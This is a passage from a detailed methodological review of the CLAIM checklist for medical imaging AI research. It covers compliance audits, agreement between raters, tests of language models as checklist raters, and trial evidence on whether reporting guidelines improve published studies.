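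After the team adjusted for factors such as year and subfield, these figures rose to about 6 and 13. An estimate that rises from 2 to 13 is unstable, and the comparison group had only 37 papers. In direct comparisons between the quarters, the differences in compliance were too small to rule out chance. The link with journal rank is therefore fairly convincing for the score but weak for compliance. The team also used each journal's 2023 rank, even for papers that were decades old.

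Even a firm link would not show that strict editors cause better reporting, because teams with a statistician and more experience may both write fuller papers and get them into better journals.

The differences between subfields are harder to interpret. Chest imaging papers had about a seventh of the odds of a high score, but their compliance was no worse than average. Raters must have marked more items as not applicable in these papers, so whether chest researchers seem to report badly depends on the measure used.

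Dividing the papers by subfield is also almost the same as dividing them by rating team. All 222 brain papers came from one review, as did all 21 paediatric papers and all six dental ones. Cardiovascular imaging differed most from the other subfields, but it had only eight papers, from two reviews. Koçak and colleagues suggest that particular research groups may explain such patterns, but lenient or strict raters could explain them just as well.

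### Criticisms from reviewers who used CLAIM

Koçak and colleagues also collected ten criticisms of CLAIM from 35 reviews. The most common was that some items do not apply to every kind of study. Several reviewers also found it subjective to decide whether a paper had reported an item sufficiently.

Others complained that the checklist gives equal weight to items of unequal importance, or that it has no standard way to calculate a result. Some items seemed too strict, too vague, impractical, or too technical for raters without training in engineering or statistics. One team found that the division into sections made papers harder to assess, and another wanted guidance on judging a manuscript together with its code.

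The 2024 update addresses the first criticism by adding a Not Applicable answer, but it does not settle how to weight items or calculate compliance. Koçak and colleagues want future versions to prescribe compliance as the measure, remove items that prove too subjective, and set weights by expert vote. However, weights would make CLAIM more of a scoring system, which its developers did not intend.

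### How far raters agree

The subjectivity would matter less if auditors measured it, but they seldom do. Of the 33 reviews, 28 used more than one reader. The readers worked independently in 22 of these and decided the final answers by consensus in 23. Only three of the 28 reported how well the readers had agreed. A consensus score alone doesn't show how many items the readers first disagreed on.

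Three reviews measured how consistently readers score papers with CLAIM, and the results are fairly reassuring. Two used the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between papers rather than differences between raters. It was 0.815 in a review of knee imaging and above 0.87 in a review of MRI for childhood cancers. The third tested whether a reader gave the same answers twice, and CLAIM did better than all but one of the other checklists compared.

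However, agreement on total scores doesn't guarantee agreement on items. If one reader ticks items 1 to 26 and another ticks items 17 to 42, both score the paper 26, but they agree on only ten items. The knee review did examine single items, and agreement varied among them. An audit's average is therefore more trustworthy than its list of missing items.

Researchers who compare raters item by item usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

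κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each tick 68% of the items at random, they will both say yes to about 46% and both say no to about 10%, so they will agree on about 56% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is only about 0.54. By a common convention, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 indicate moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial agreement.

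### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Reporting levels are similar in newer audits. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* (Fanelli, Tisci and colleagues, 2026) examined ten studies of AI that detects or predicts problems around dental implants on X-rays. Mean compliance was 73.3% (range 67.5% to 82.5%). No team tested its model externally, described the patients in each partition, registered the study or made a protocol available, and only one justified its sample size.

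Salama, Godinich and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity*, found a mean CLAIM adherence of 71% in 34 studies of heart imaging in patients who receive radiotherapy. Using QUADAS-2, a risk-of-bias tool for diagnostic studies, they rated 82% of the same studies at high risk of bias. Their rule was strict, as a single unfavourable answer put a whole domain at high risk, but the results still show why auditors should not treat CLAIM compliance as a measure of quality.

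Some auditors still treat adherence to CLAIM as a possible sign of methodological quality. The review *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology* acknowledges that CLAIM is not a risk-of-bias tool, but argues that adherence may be one such sign because papers in higher-ranked journals adhere better and those journals have stricter peer review. This argument is weak because the link between adherence and journal rank is unstable, and because it assumes that prestigious journals publish studies with sounder methods.

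The two averages do not show that dental researchers report better than heart researchers, because Fanelli and colleagues used the 42-item list and Salama and colleagues used the updated one. How inapplicable items are counted can also reverse the order. Fanelli and colleagues left them out. For a paper with 40 applicable items, 73.3% is about 29 items. Dividing by all 42 items instead gives about 70%, which is below the 71% for the heart studies.

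The audits also differ in their number of raters. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) had one reviewer apply CLAIM to 34 studies and a second check a random selection. The paediatric review used one reviewer throughout. A larger sample, such as the 325 papers that Spaanderman and colleagues scored, makes an average more precise but doesn't remove the effect of how strictly the raters score.

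Some auditors still use the 2020 checklist in 2026, so readers comparing audits need to know which version each one used. Item 13 covers missing data in the 2020 version but the image acquisition protocol in the 2024 version. A score of 26 is 62% of the 2020 checklist but 59% of the 2024 one.

### Language models as raters

Answering 42 questions about each of several hundred papers is slow, and Koçak and colleagues suggest that language models could make the answers more consistent. Nobody seems to have published a test of a language model on CLAIM, so the evidence comes from tests on similar checklists.

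*Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) tests six models on whether 41 trials of AI tools reported the 11 items that CONSORT-AI adds to the general guideline for trials. The best model, a version of GPT-4, agreed with published human ratings 86.5% of the time. On the item about which input data a trial included or excluded, the six models' average agreement was only 48.8%. Human raters also disagreed with each other at times, with a kappa of 0.65 between two teams.

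*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested models on 150 trials using the general CONSORT guideline. The two best models reached a kappa of only 0.28 with the experts and could not reliably detect what the trial reports had left out.

That failing is serious because audits are meant to find omissions, and a high rate of agreement can hide it. Suppose a paper reports 28 of 42 applicable items, and a model marks all 28 as reported but also marks half of the 14 missing ones. The model agrees with a careful human on 35 of the 42 items, or 83%, but it puts the paper's compliance at 83% when the true figure is 67%.

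Other tests found the same leniency. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) reports that earlier models overestimated adherence to PRISMA, the reporting guideline for systematic reviews, by 23% to 30%. In *Agentic AI Framework for Hypothesis-to-Report Clinical Research* (2026), a model and a human checked three reports against a list based on TRIPOD+AI and agreed with a kappa of 0.70. The model accepted code "available upon request" as sufficient access, whereas the human wanted a public repository. The model also often missed faults in figures, which would make it less reliable for checking CLAIM, because some of the answers are in flowcharts and example images.

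Newer models have done better in some tests. *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors* compared ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with human reviewers and the papers' own authors on STROBE, the guideline for observational studies, and found 85% overall agreement. But only 17 of the 189 papers screened had a complete, accessible checklist. Authors who supply one probably report more than most, and agreement is easier when nearly every answer is yes.

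*Methodological quality of cardiac CT and MRI radiomics studies* is the closest test to CLAIM. It compared ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking with three human readers on 30 radiomics studies of the heart, using two scores for the quality of radiomics research. On the newer score, METRICS, the model's median was 0.62 and the readers' medians were 0.61 to 0.65. On the older Radiomics Quality Score, the model's median was 27% and each reader's was 39%. A model can therefore match human raters on one instrument and be much stricter on another, so good results with STROBE or METRICS do not show that it would assess CLAIM compliance well.

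The choice of model also affects the measured compliance. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, three models scored the same 20 trials with identical instructions. Mean compliance was 54.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80.8% with ChatGPT-4o, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. This 26-point gap is far larger than the one between the dental and heart audits. An auditor who uses a model should name the exact version and check a sample of its answers by hand, including some of the items it ticked.

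Authors can also use such software before submitting a paper. *CheckSupport* (2026) describes a tool that runs a language model locally, picks a suitable reporting checklist for a manuscript and fills it in. An author can correct its mistakes more easily than an auditor, because she knows what her team did. But if the tool ticks an item she forgot to report, she may never notice the omission.

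## The same 325 studies scored against both guidelines

Spaanderman and colleagues scored the same 325 papers against both CLAIM 2024 and FUTURE-AI. The papers were about AI that diagnoses bone and soft-tissue tumours on medical scans or predicts their course. Most radiologists seldom see these tumours, so software could help, but the list of AI products approved by the FDA, the US medical device regulator, included none for them. On average, the papers earned 55% of the available points on CLAIM and 17% on FUTURE-AI.

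### How the reviewers scored the papers

The reviewers searched five databases up to July 2024 and found 15,015 records, or 9,348 without duplicates. They read 454 papers in full and kept 325, most of them from the last five years. Of the 325 studies, 272 used only existing data and 190 took all their data from a single centre.

The reviewers split three broad CLAIM items (4, 7 and 9), on aims, data sources and preprocessing, into twelve parts, which raised the total from 44 items to 53. Those three items therefore account for 23% of the points instead of 7%. Each paper got 0 or 1 for each CLAIM item, and 0, 0.5 (for a partial answer) or 1 for each of FUTURE-AI's 30 recommendations.

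They then divided each paper's points by the maximum, so a paper lost points for items that did not apply to it. CLAIM compliance excludes such items, so the 55% is not a compliance figure and is not comparable with the 68% median from the umbrella review. The effect is probably small. If three of the 53 items did not apply to a typical paper, excluding them would raise its score from 55% to 58%.

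Three reviewers first scored the same 45 papers, 15 of which later dropped out of the review. They measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, then met to settle their differences and scored the same papers again several weeks later. Kappa rose from 0.58 to 0.80 for CLAIM and from 0.68 to 0.92 for FUTURE-AI. The second values overstate agreement because the reviewers had already discussed these papers, and new papers would have been a fairer test. A single kappa for a whole guideline also includes agreement on easy items, such as the five FUTURE-AI recommendations that no paper met.

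Only one reviewer scored each of the remaining 295 papers, consulting the other reviewers when in doubt. The averages over all 325 papers are probably reliable, but the score of any one paper is less so.

### The results

On CLAIM, the papers scored best on information that is hard to leave out of a paper. They earned 98% of the points for title and abstract, 89% for study design and 87% for the division of the data, but only 40% for training and 38% for evaluation. Only 4% explained the size of their test set, 8% reported how they handled missing data, and fewer than one in five analysed the model's mistakes. Scores ranged from 4 to 48 out of 53.

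No paper scored more than 11.5 out of 30 on FUTURE-AI, and the mean was 5.1. The principles differed a great deal.

| FUTURE-AI heading | Points available | Mean points | Mean share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 1.1 | 37% |
| General | 7 | 2.2 | 32% |
| Universality | 4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Robustness | 3 | 0.4 | 14% |
| Usability | 5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Explainability | 2 | 0.1 | 4% |
| Traceability | 6 | 0.1 | 1% |

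Only six of the 30 recommendations earned points for more than half of the papers: recording patients' attributes, using community standards, defining the intended use, involving several disciplines, protecting privacy and planning the evaluation. Hospital research teams do most of these things anyway. These six would supply 2.3 of the 5.1 points even if papers got only half a point each time they scored.

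This is also why fairness scores highest. About 83% of the papers earned credit for recording patients' attributes (Fairness 2), which a team can do without checking whether the model works equally well for men and women. The review is unclear about how many teams did check. According to its discussion, "almost half" of the papers did not assess bias, which would mean that more than half did, but Fairness 3 is not among the six recommendations that more than half of the papers met.

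Few teams shared the data or code that others would need to check their work. Of the 325 studies, five made their data available and 23 their code. Another 82 offered the data on request, but such offers may mean little. Spaanderman and colleagues cite a study in which only 6.8% of authors who made such an offer supplied the data.

### Why the two scores are so far apart

CLAIM scores were 38 percentage points higher largely because CLAIM also gives points for things like a structured abstract and a stated study design, for which FUTURE-AI gives none. On subjects that both guidelines cover, the papers did badly by either standard. About 22% of the papers had an external test, and the mean score for FUTURE-AI's universality principle was 20%. Robustness scored 14% on both guidelines, although CLAIM's item 30 and FUTURE-AI's robustness principle have different requirements. Explainability scored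 13% on CLAIM and 4% on FUTURE-AI. These scores do not support reading the gap as proof that researchers describe their work well and do it badly.

The reviewers also seem to have scored part of CLAIM as if it were a guideline for conducting studies. They give 22% both as the share of papers with an external test and as the result for item 33, so a paper that acknowledged having no external test and justified it apparently got no credit. A more literal reading of the item would have widened the gap.

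Some FUTURE-AI recommendations concern duties after release, which a research paper about an experimental model cannot show. This explains much of the 1% score for traceability but little of the low total. Seven of the 30 recommendations belong to the deployment phase, and if all 5.1 points came from the other 23, the score on those would still be only 22%.

The reviewers made a similar check using FUTURE-AI's two levels. The studies averaged 2.9 out of 12 (24%) on the items the consortium highly recommends even for proof-of-concept tools. These items include training on representative data, listing the sources of variation and testing on outside data, all of which a research team can do and report.

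The reviewers count 28 items in this calculation, but the list that Lekadir and colleagues published has 30. For research tools, the reviewers count 12 highly recommended and 16 recommended items, while the published list has 13 and 17. For deployable tools, they count 24 and 4, while the list has 26 and 4. The levels may come from an earlier draft, since *ESR Essentials*, a guide to judging the value of radiology AI, also gives FUTURE-AI 28 recommendations. The error barely affects the result. The points in the subtotals add up to about 5.1, the mean total for all 30 items, so the two missing items must have contributed almost nothing. With 13 highly recommended items instead of 12, the 24% becomes 22%.

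Spaanderman and colleagues say that the poor FUTURE-AI results "are expected as these guidelines are recent and set high requirements". The guideline was certainly recent. It appeared more than six months after the search closed, so none of the 325 teams could have followed the final version. Scores on both guidelines rose slightly over the years.

The timing is a good reason not to blame the researchers, but it does not make their models any better tested. The FUTURE-AI score is best read as a measure of how far the field is from usable tools, and it supports the reviewers' conclusion that these models are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

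The low CLAIM score may be partly due to a poor fit between the guideline and the papers. In 221 of the papers (68%), the researchers fed hand-crafted image features, such as measures of texture and shape, into a machine learning model. This is close to radiomics, which the CLAIM 2024 panel left to other guidelines, and some CLAIM items, such as the source of a model's starting weights, suit deep learning better. But the reviewers found no clear difference in scores between methods, except that papers applying plain statistics to hand-crafted features scored lower than those using some form of machine learning. The poor fit therefore probably had little effect on the average. CLAIM scores don't measure how well these papers reported the steps specific to radiomics.

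The review's last author, Martijn Starmans, is also the last author of FUTURE-AI, and according to Lekadir and colleagues the first and last authors wrote the first draft of that paper. Part of the review's funding came from EuCanImage, one of the five European projects behind the guideline. People who helped to write a recommendation have an advantage in scoring because they know what it was supposed to mean. They also have an interest in showing that the field needs it, which strict marking would serve. The reviewers have put every paper's score for every item online, so anyone who suspects the marking was too strict can rescore a sample.

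### The 20 best papers with external tests

The reviewers thought it pointless to compare the performance of models from poorly documented studies, so they gave performance figures only for the 20 papers with the highest combined scores among those with an external test. These papers averaged 76% on CLAIM and 28% on FUTURE-AI, a gap of 48 points, compared with 38 points across all the studies.

The external tests were often limited. Twelve of the 20 teams used patients from a single outside centre, and only two added a prospective test. One test had 30 patients. AUCs in the review's table ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, but its discussion gives a range of 0.784 to 0.948, which leaves out the weakest results.

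One model in this group was meant to predict which patients with high-grade soft-tissue sarcoma would respond completely to treatment before surgery. In 53 patients from another centre, its accuracy was 86% but its sensitivity was 20%, so it missed four out of five complete responders. Its AUC was 0.75, with a confidence interval from 0.56, barely better than chance, to 0.93. The paper is among the best of the 325 by the two guidelines, and because the authors reported fully, readers can see that the model is of little use.

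### Other studies that score against FUTURE-AI

FUTURE-AI has no official scoring method, and the results depend heavily on how reviewers score. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* recorded only whether each of 67 papers reported something under each principle, and its results were far more favourable. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) applied the principles to the public summaries of AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2021 to 2025. For the tumour papers, the table gives the average percentage of available points. For the other two sets of documents, it gives the percentage with some evidence.

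| Review | What it scored | Robustness | Fairness | Traceability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaanderman and colleagues | 325 papers, 30 items each | 14% | 37% | 1% | 4% |
| *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* | 67 papers, one mark per principle | 94% | 51% | 81% | 72% |
| Salih and colleagues | 519 FDA summaries, one mark per principle | 58% | 25% | 8% | 4% |

Traceability is 1% in one row and 81% in another mainly because the reviewers counted different things. In the foundation model review, a paper usually earned the mark by documenting how the team built and evaluated the model. Spaanderman and colleagues looked for six things, including a risk file, audits and logs. The foundation model review was also lenient on robustness. It credited 63 of the 67 papers, though by its own count only four tested how the model performed across different scanners. Everyone who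 wrote the foundation model review works for Quibim, a company that makes imaging software.

The FDA summaries are relevant to the objection about duties after release because companies that sell a device, unlike university researchers, have to think about logs and audits. Only 43 of the 519 summaries contained evidence of traceability, and none covered all six principles. However, a manufacturer writes its summary to get the device cleared, so the summary could at most describe plans for monitoring, and Salih and colleagues accept that a gap may mean missing work or missing disclosure. Lekadir, FUTURE-AI's first author, is also the last author of this study.

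The FDA figures would be lower still if Salih and colleagues had counted all 1,105 summaries they started with. They dropped 586 summaries because they held no relevant evidence, then reported that about a quarter of the remaining 519 had no evidence for any principle. With all 1,105 counted, robustness falls from 58% to 27% and traceability from 8% to 4%, and about 65% of the summaries have no evidence for any of the six principles.

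Dimitsaki, Natsiavas and Jaulent (2024), in *Applying AI to Structured Real-World Data for Pharmacovigilance Purposes*, come closest to repeating the tumour review's check on research-level items. They scored 36 studies of AI that looks for side effects of medicines in health records, answering yes or no on 12 items that the consortium highly recommends for proof-of-concept tools. Their list omits one of the 13 published items, General 3, on measures against identified risks, which again suggests that it came from an earlier draft. The 36 studies averaged about 60%, compared with 24% for the tumour papers on nearly the same items.

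Researchers on drug safety may be more careful than those on tumour imaging, but the marking was also easier. Dimitsaki and colleagues describe Explainability 1 as the use of an interpretable or explainable model, whereas FUTURE-AI asks developers to find out from users whether they need explanations and of what kind. A team could therefore pass by using a simple logistic regression, without consulting any doctors. For robustness, the reviewers' examples of a sufficient measure include regularisation, a routine way to limit overfitting. When they assessed risk of bias, they found selection bias, meaning data that underrepresent the target population, in 21 of the 36 studies, including two of the three with the top FUTURE-AI score of 75%.

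## Whether using a checklist improves published studies

People who say that a checklist improves the "quality" of research may mean that papers report more of what readers need, that studies use sounder methods, or that hospitals end up with tools that work better for patients. One of these improvements does not guarantee the others. The single-hospital pneumothorax paper reported almost every CLAIM item, yet its model might fail at other hospitals. Nearly all the research on checklists measures how fully papers report their studies, because anyone can count the items in a published paper.

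A checklist makes a paper more complete only if the author reads it early enough to act on it and fills it in truthfully. An editor or reviewer then has to compare the form with the manuscript, and the author has to correct the paper. Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of CLAIM or any other checklist for imaging AI, so the best evidence comes from studies of reporting guidelines for clinical trials and animal experiments.

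### Reading the checklist early

An author who left out the make of scanner can look it up at the last minute, but if they never worked out how many test patients the study needed, they can only admit it. *Effect of using report guidelines during peer review on final manuscript quality* (2011), a note from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), therefore advises authors to know the requirements "at the very beginning of their study". *Reporting checklists* (2025), a commentary in a radiology journal, calls in its subtitle for checklists to become "a tool before submission".

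Many authors first open the checklist when they submit. *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates* (Struthers, Harwood and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by the UK EQUATOR Centre, which compared 20 manuscripts before and after their authors completed a checklist at submission. Five authors added to their methods sections, and their papers went from reporting 63% of the items to 74%. If the other 15 changed nothing, the average gain across all 20 was about 3 percentage points.

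The team then tried to reach authors sooner, recruiting 130 researchers who were starting to write up a health study. Half received a Word template with the guideline's items already in place and links to good examples. The others received general advice and the name of the right guideline. Only 37 people sent back a manuscript, though the team had planned for 206. The template group reported 57% of the items and the other group 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

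An earlier trial of a writing tool called COBWEB had a clearer result. Students wrote six sections of a trial report from a published protocol, and those with the tool reported more completely. The trial shows that people can use such guidance in a supervised session, but it is weaker evidence about busy researchers working alone.

Even the template came too late to change how the studies were designed. A fair test of whether a reporting guideline leads to sounder methods would give teams the guideline before they collect data.

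### Filling it in truthfully

Kocak, Keles and Akinci D'Antonoli (2024), in *Self-reporting with checklists in artificial intelligence research on medical imaging*, searched three databases for papers that had cited CLAIM by 29 April 2023. They found 391 citations and kept 118 research papers, which two readers assessed independently with some help from automatic annotation. Of these, 12 supplied a completed checklist, 70 mentioned following CLAIM in some way but did not supply one, and 36 cited it for other reasons.

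Of the 118 papers, 82 claimed adherence, and 70 of those (85%) gave no checklist. *Reporting checklists as compulsory supplements to artificial intelligence manuscript submissions* (Klontzas, 2024), an editorial by one of the people who updated CLAIM, gives the figure for papers claiming adherence as almost 60%. That is too low, since the 70 papers are 59% of all 118, including those that did not claim adherence.

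The readers also checked the 12 completed forms item by item. On average, 81% of the claims in a form were correct, ranging from 57% to 93%. At the average rate, an author who ticked all 42 items on the 2020 list would have made about eight false claims. With only 12 forms, the true average could be about six points higher or lower. Authors who publish their form probably take more care than those who only mention CLAIM.

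A false claim to have reported an item is not necessarily dishonest, because the author may think partial reporting deserves a tick and a strict reader may disagree.

Clinical trial researchers make similar mistakes. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, picked 12 trials at random from three journals that require a completed CONSORT form and publish it. Six of the trials needed a special version of the form, such as the one for trials that randomise whole groups of people, but none used it. Of the other six forms, only one matched its paper on all six items examined. One team ticked the item on how it kept the next patient's assignment secret, but wrote in its paper only that somebody picked a card blindly.

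The forms were also hard to check because authors gave page numbers from the submitted manuscript, which no longer matched after review and typesetting. Blanco and colleagues suggest naming the section and paragraph instead. The CLAIM 2024 form asks for page and line numbers, so it has the same weakness.

### Checking the form against the manuscript

*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, an umbrella review by Koçak and colleagues, reports that journals in radiology and related fields recommend CLAIM more than any other AI guideline but rarely require one. Editors therefore often have no completed checklist to check. The review also found no clear difference in adherence between journal articles, conference papers and preprints, which are not peer reviewed. If journals enforced CLAIM strictly, their articles should report more of its items than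 the other two types. But the sample contained few preprints, so the review could have detected only a large difference.

Several trials tested what happens when a journal asks for a checklist and nobody verifies it. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) studied ARRIVE, the reporting guideline for animal research, by randomising 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2015. For half, the journal asked the authors for a completed checklist with page numbers and sent a reminder if none came. It never compared the checklists with the manuscripts.

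The journal accepted 672 of the papers. Assessors scored them on ARRIVE's 38 subitems without knowing which group each paper was in. No paper in either group met all 38, so the trial's main measure, the share of papers with full compliance, was too strict to show any difference.

The typical paper met 39.5% of the subitems with the request and 36.8% without it. The only subitem that clearly improved was the animals' living conditions, such as temperature and food, which an author can look up after the experiment. The share of papers reporting them rose from 52% to 74%. The share that explained the number of animals rose from 3.5% to 7.5%, but this change was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Of the 38 subitems, 29 were at least slightly better in the group that received the request and six were worse, which would fit a small general gain.

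Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, worked with 46 journals that recommended CONSORT but did not require its checklist. When authors revised their papers, half received a checklist tailored to their kind of trial and half received only a tool for drawing the patient flowchart. Reporting of the most important items was 51% with the tailored checklist and 47% without it. The researchers had hoped for a gain of 15 points. The upper limit of their confidence interval was 10, so a gain of 15 is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. David Moher and Doug Altman, two leaders of the group behind CONSORT, co-wrote the study and had reason to want a better result.

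In the same trial, the team had to discard 127 of its 324 manuscripts, mostly because they did not report randomised trials. Cobo and González (2016) point out in *Taking advantage of unexpected WebCONSORT results* that editorial staff had selected these manuscripts despite clear instructions. Staff who cannot recognise a randomised trial are unlikely to check a CONSORT form well.

Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tested whether manuscripts improve more when peer reviewers are sent a reporting guideline or when a statistician joins them. They rated 115 manuscripts at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* before and after review, on a scale from 36 to 180 points. Sending the guideline added 0.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 2.1), whereas adding a statistician added 5.5 points (4.3 to 6.7). The journal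 only suggested that reviewers use the guideline, and nobody asked them whether they had.

*Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review on quality* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) reports a second trial at the same journal, in which some papers received an additional review based on the guidelines. EASE describes the improvement as moderate. The meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined the two trials, with 60 manuscripts from the 2007 trial and 92 from the second, 152 in total. The pooled effect was small, at 0.19 standard deviations, and the interval ran from −0.22 to 0.61, so the evidence is compatible with slight harm or a useful gain.

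In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) emailed reviewers the ten most important items that authors often leave out, with a short explanation of each, and asked them to request whatever was missing. They tested this in one trial on reports of finished clinical trials at seven journals and another on trial protocols at *BMJ Open*, and neither found a clear benefit.

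A trained checker had a much larger effect. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, studied 24 manuscripts submitted to *BMJ Open* with a completed CONSORT form. Before peer review, they adequately reported fewer than five of eight core items on average. For half of them, a researcher who knew CONSORT well used the form to find each item in the text, then wrote the authors specific requests with examples. After revision, those papers reported 7.0 items on average, compared with 5.7 in the other group.

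This is the most encouraging result of the trials, but it comes from only 12 papers per group at one journal, and the lead investigator did all the checking himself. The team also estimated final scores for six papers that the journal rejected. The table gives the main result of each trial that measured the share of items reported.

| Trial | What it added | Papers analysed | Items reported with it | Items reported without it | Difference in points (95% interval) |
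|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struthers and colleagues | A template while writing | 37 | 57% | 50% | 7 (−5 to 18) |
| Hair and colleagues | A request for a checklist at submission | 672 | 39.5% | 36.8% | 2.7 (medians, no interval) |
| Hopewell and colleagues | A tailored checklist at revision | 197 | 51% | 47% | 4 (−2 to 10) |
| Speich and colleagues, trial reports | A reminder to reviewers | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
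| Speich and colleagues, protocols | A reminder to reviewers | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Blanco and colleagues, 2020 | A check by an expert | 24 | 88% | 71% | 18 (4 to 32) |

The percentages cannot be compared between rows, because each team scored a different list of items. The differences are more comparable. A gain of 4 percentage points on a 42-item list like CLAIM 2020 would mean fewer than two extra items per paper.

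People who check papers against a reporting checklist may not need to be experts. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers using a CONSORT-based tool spotted poor reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. The study measured only detection, so it does not show whether authors would have corrected their papers.

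### Journals that endorse a guideline

The older and larger body of observational research is more favourable to checklists than the trials are. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 randomised trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports than other journals on 25 of 27 measures, and the difference was statistically significant at the review's strict 1% level on five of these.

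Papers in the endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to explain how the team kept upcoming treatment assignments secret. If 30% of papers in other journals explained this, about 54% of those in the endorsing journals would.

However, none of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment. Journals choose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that do may also have stricter editors and attract better-funded authors. Endorsement could mean anything from a sentence in the instructions for authors to a compulsory form. Three of the five people who wrote the summary lead the CONSORT group, though they openly acknowledge these weaknesses.

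Research on other guidelines is less favourable. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* describes a review of nine guidelines that reached no firm conclusion about the effect of journal endorsement. It also describes a study of STARD, the model for CLAIM. Reporting improved somewhat after STARD appeared, most noticeably in journals that adopted it.

### Reporting before and after CLAIM

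The nearest thing to a test of CLAIM itself is Koçak and colleagues' comparison of the 421 papers from before and after the checklist's publication in 2020. Compliance was higher afterwards, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large (P = 0.004). The raw score was not clearly different, and chance could plausibly explain the difference observed (P = 0.153).

After 2020, neither compliance (rank correlation −0.06) nor the score (−0.03) continued to rise with the year of publication. If authors were gradually learning to use CLAIM, reporting should have kept improving.

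Compliance also rises when raters excuse more items, so the later papers may not have contained more information. Even a clear rise in both measures would not isolate the effect of CLAIM, because researchers, software and journal policies all changed over the same years, and different teams of raters scored different papers. In the tumour review by Spaanderman and colleagues, scores on FUTURE-AI also rose over the years, although its final version was published after all the papers reviewed. Trends also differed among the items CLAIM asks for. Over the whole period, authors became more likely to report the sample size and the level of data separation, but less likely to explain their choice of reference standard or measure disagreement between annotators.

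The comparison could also miss a real benefit, because most authors of the later papers may never have used the checklist. If one in 20 did and each reported 10 points more as a result, the average would rise by only half a point.

A better design would compare journals that began to require CLAIM with similar journals that did not, over the same years. Hair and colleagues cite such a comparison from the life sciences. Ten *Nature* journals made a reporting checklist compulsory at the first revision, and their reporting improved significantly relative to the comparison journals.

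A randomised trial of CLAIM would be better still, and it need not be enormous. The middle half of the papers in the umbrella review had a compliance between 59% and 75%, which implies a standard deviation of about 12 points. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain gives:

papers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 12² ÷ 5² ≈ 90

A trial would therefore need about 180 published papers. If the journals accepted half of the manuscripts they reviewed, the organisers would have to randomise about 360 manuscripts, fewer than Speich and colleagues randomised for their trial reports.

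### Sounder methods and better tools

Well-reported studies often have sounder methods too. In *Artificial intelligence for MRI stroke detection*, a systematic review, studies at low risk of bias reported 84% of the items on MI-CLAIM, a separate checklist for clinical AI, while the others reported 63%. None of the studies said it had followed MI-CLAIM, so the checklist is unlikely to have caused the difference. Some teams are probably more careful in both their research and their writing. Reviewers also find it easier to rate a study as low risk of bias when the paper explains what the team did.

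The randomised trials provide little evidence on whether checklists improve methods, because the researchers had usually finished their studies before anyone showed them a checklist. The protocols in the trial by Speich and colleagues are a possible exception, since a reviewer's question about a protocol might still change the study, but the difference was smallest in that trial.

None of the trials measured whether patients benefited. For imaging AI, *Quality of reporting of studies on artificial intelligence in radiology* suggests studying whether papers that adhere to CLAIM are more likely to lead to clinical use. Any link found would again be a correlation.

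### The case for checklists

The trials may underestimate the effect of guidelines, because their comparison groups were already using them to some extent. *PLOS ONE* encouraged all its authors to follow ARRIVE, every journal in the WebCONSORT trial endorsed CONSORT, and *BMJ Open* required the CONSORT form from both groups. So each trial measured the effect of one more prompt to use a guideline. The effect of having a guideline at all could be larger, but a trial can't measure that now because researchers already have access to CONSORT. Some of the difference that Turner and colleagues found between journals may be a real effect of the guideline.

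Small gains in reporting can also be worthwhile when they take little extra time. In the ARRIVE trial, requesting a checklist lengthened the median time manuscripts spent in the editorial office from six days to nine, but it did not slow the later stages of review. One more reported item per paper, across thousands of papers, gives systematic reviewers noticeably more information.

A checklist can also help readers when it doesn't help authors. A peer reviewer who knows that CLAIM includes the level of data separation will notice when a paper omits it, and can ask whether the same patients were in the training and testing data. In the successful check at *BMJ Open*, the expert likewise used CONSORT to decide what to look for, and the authors' own form to find it.

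### The case that checklists become a formality

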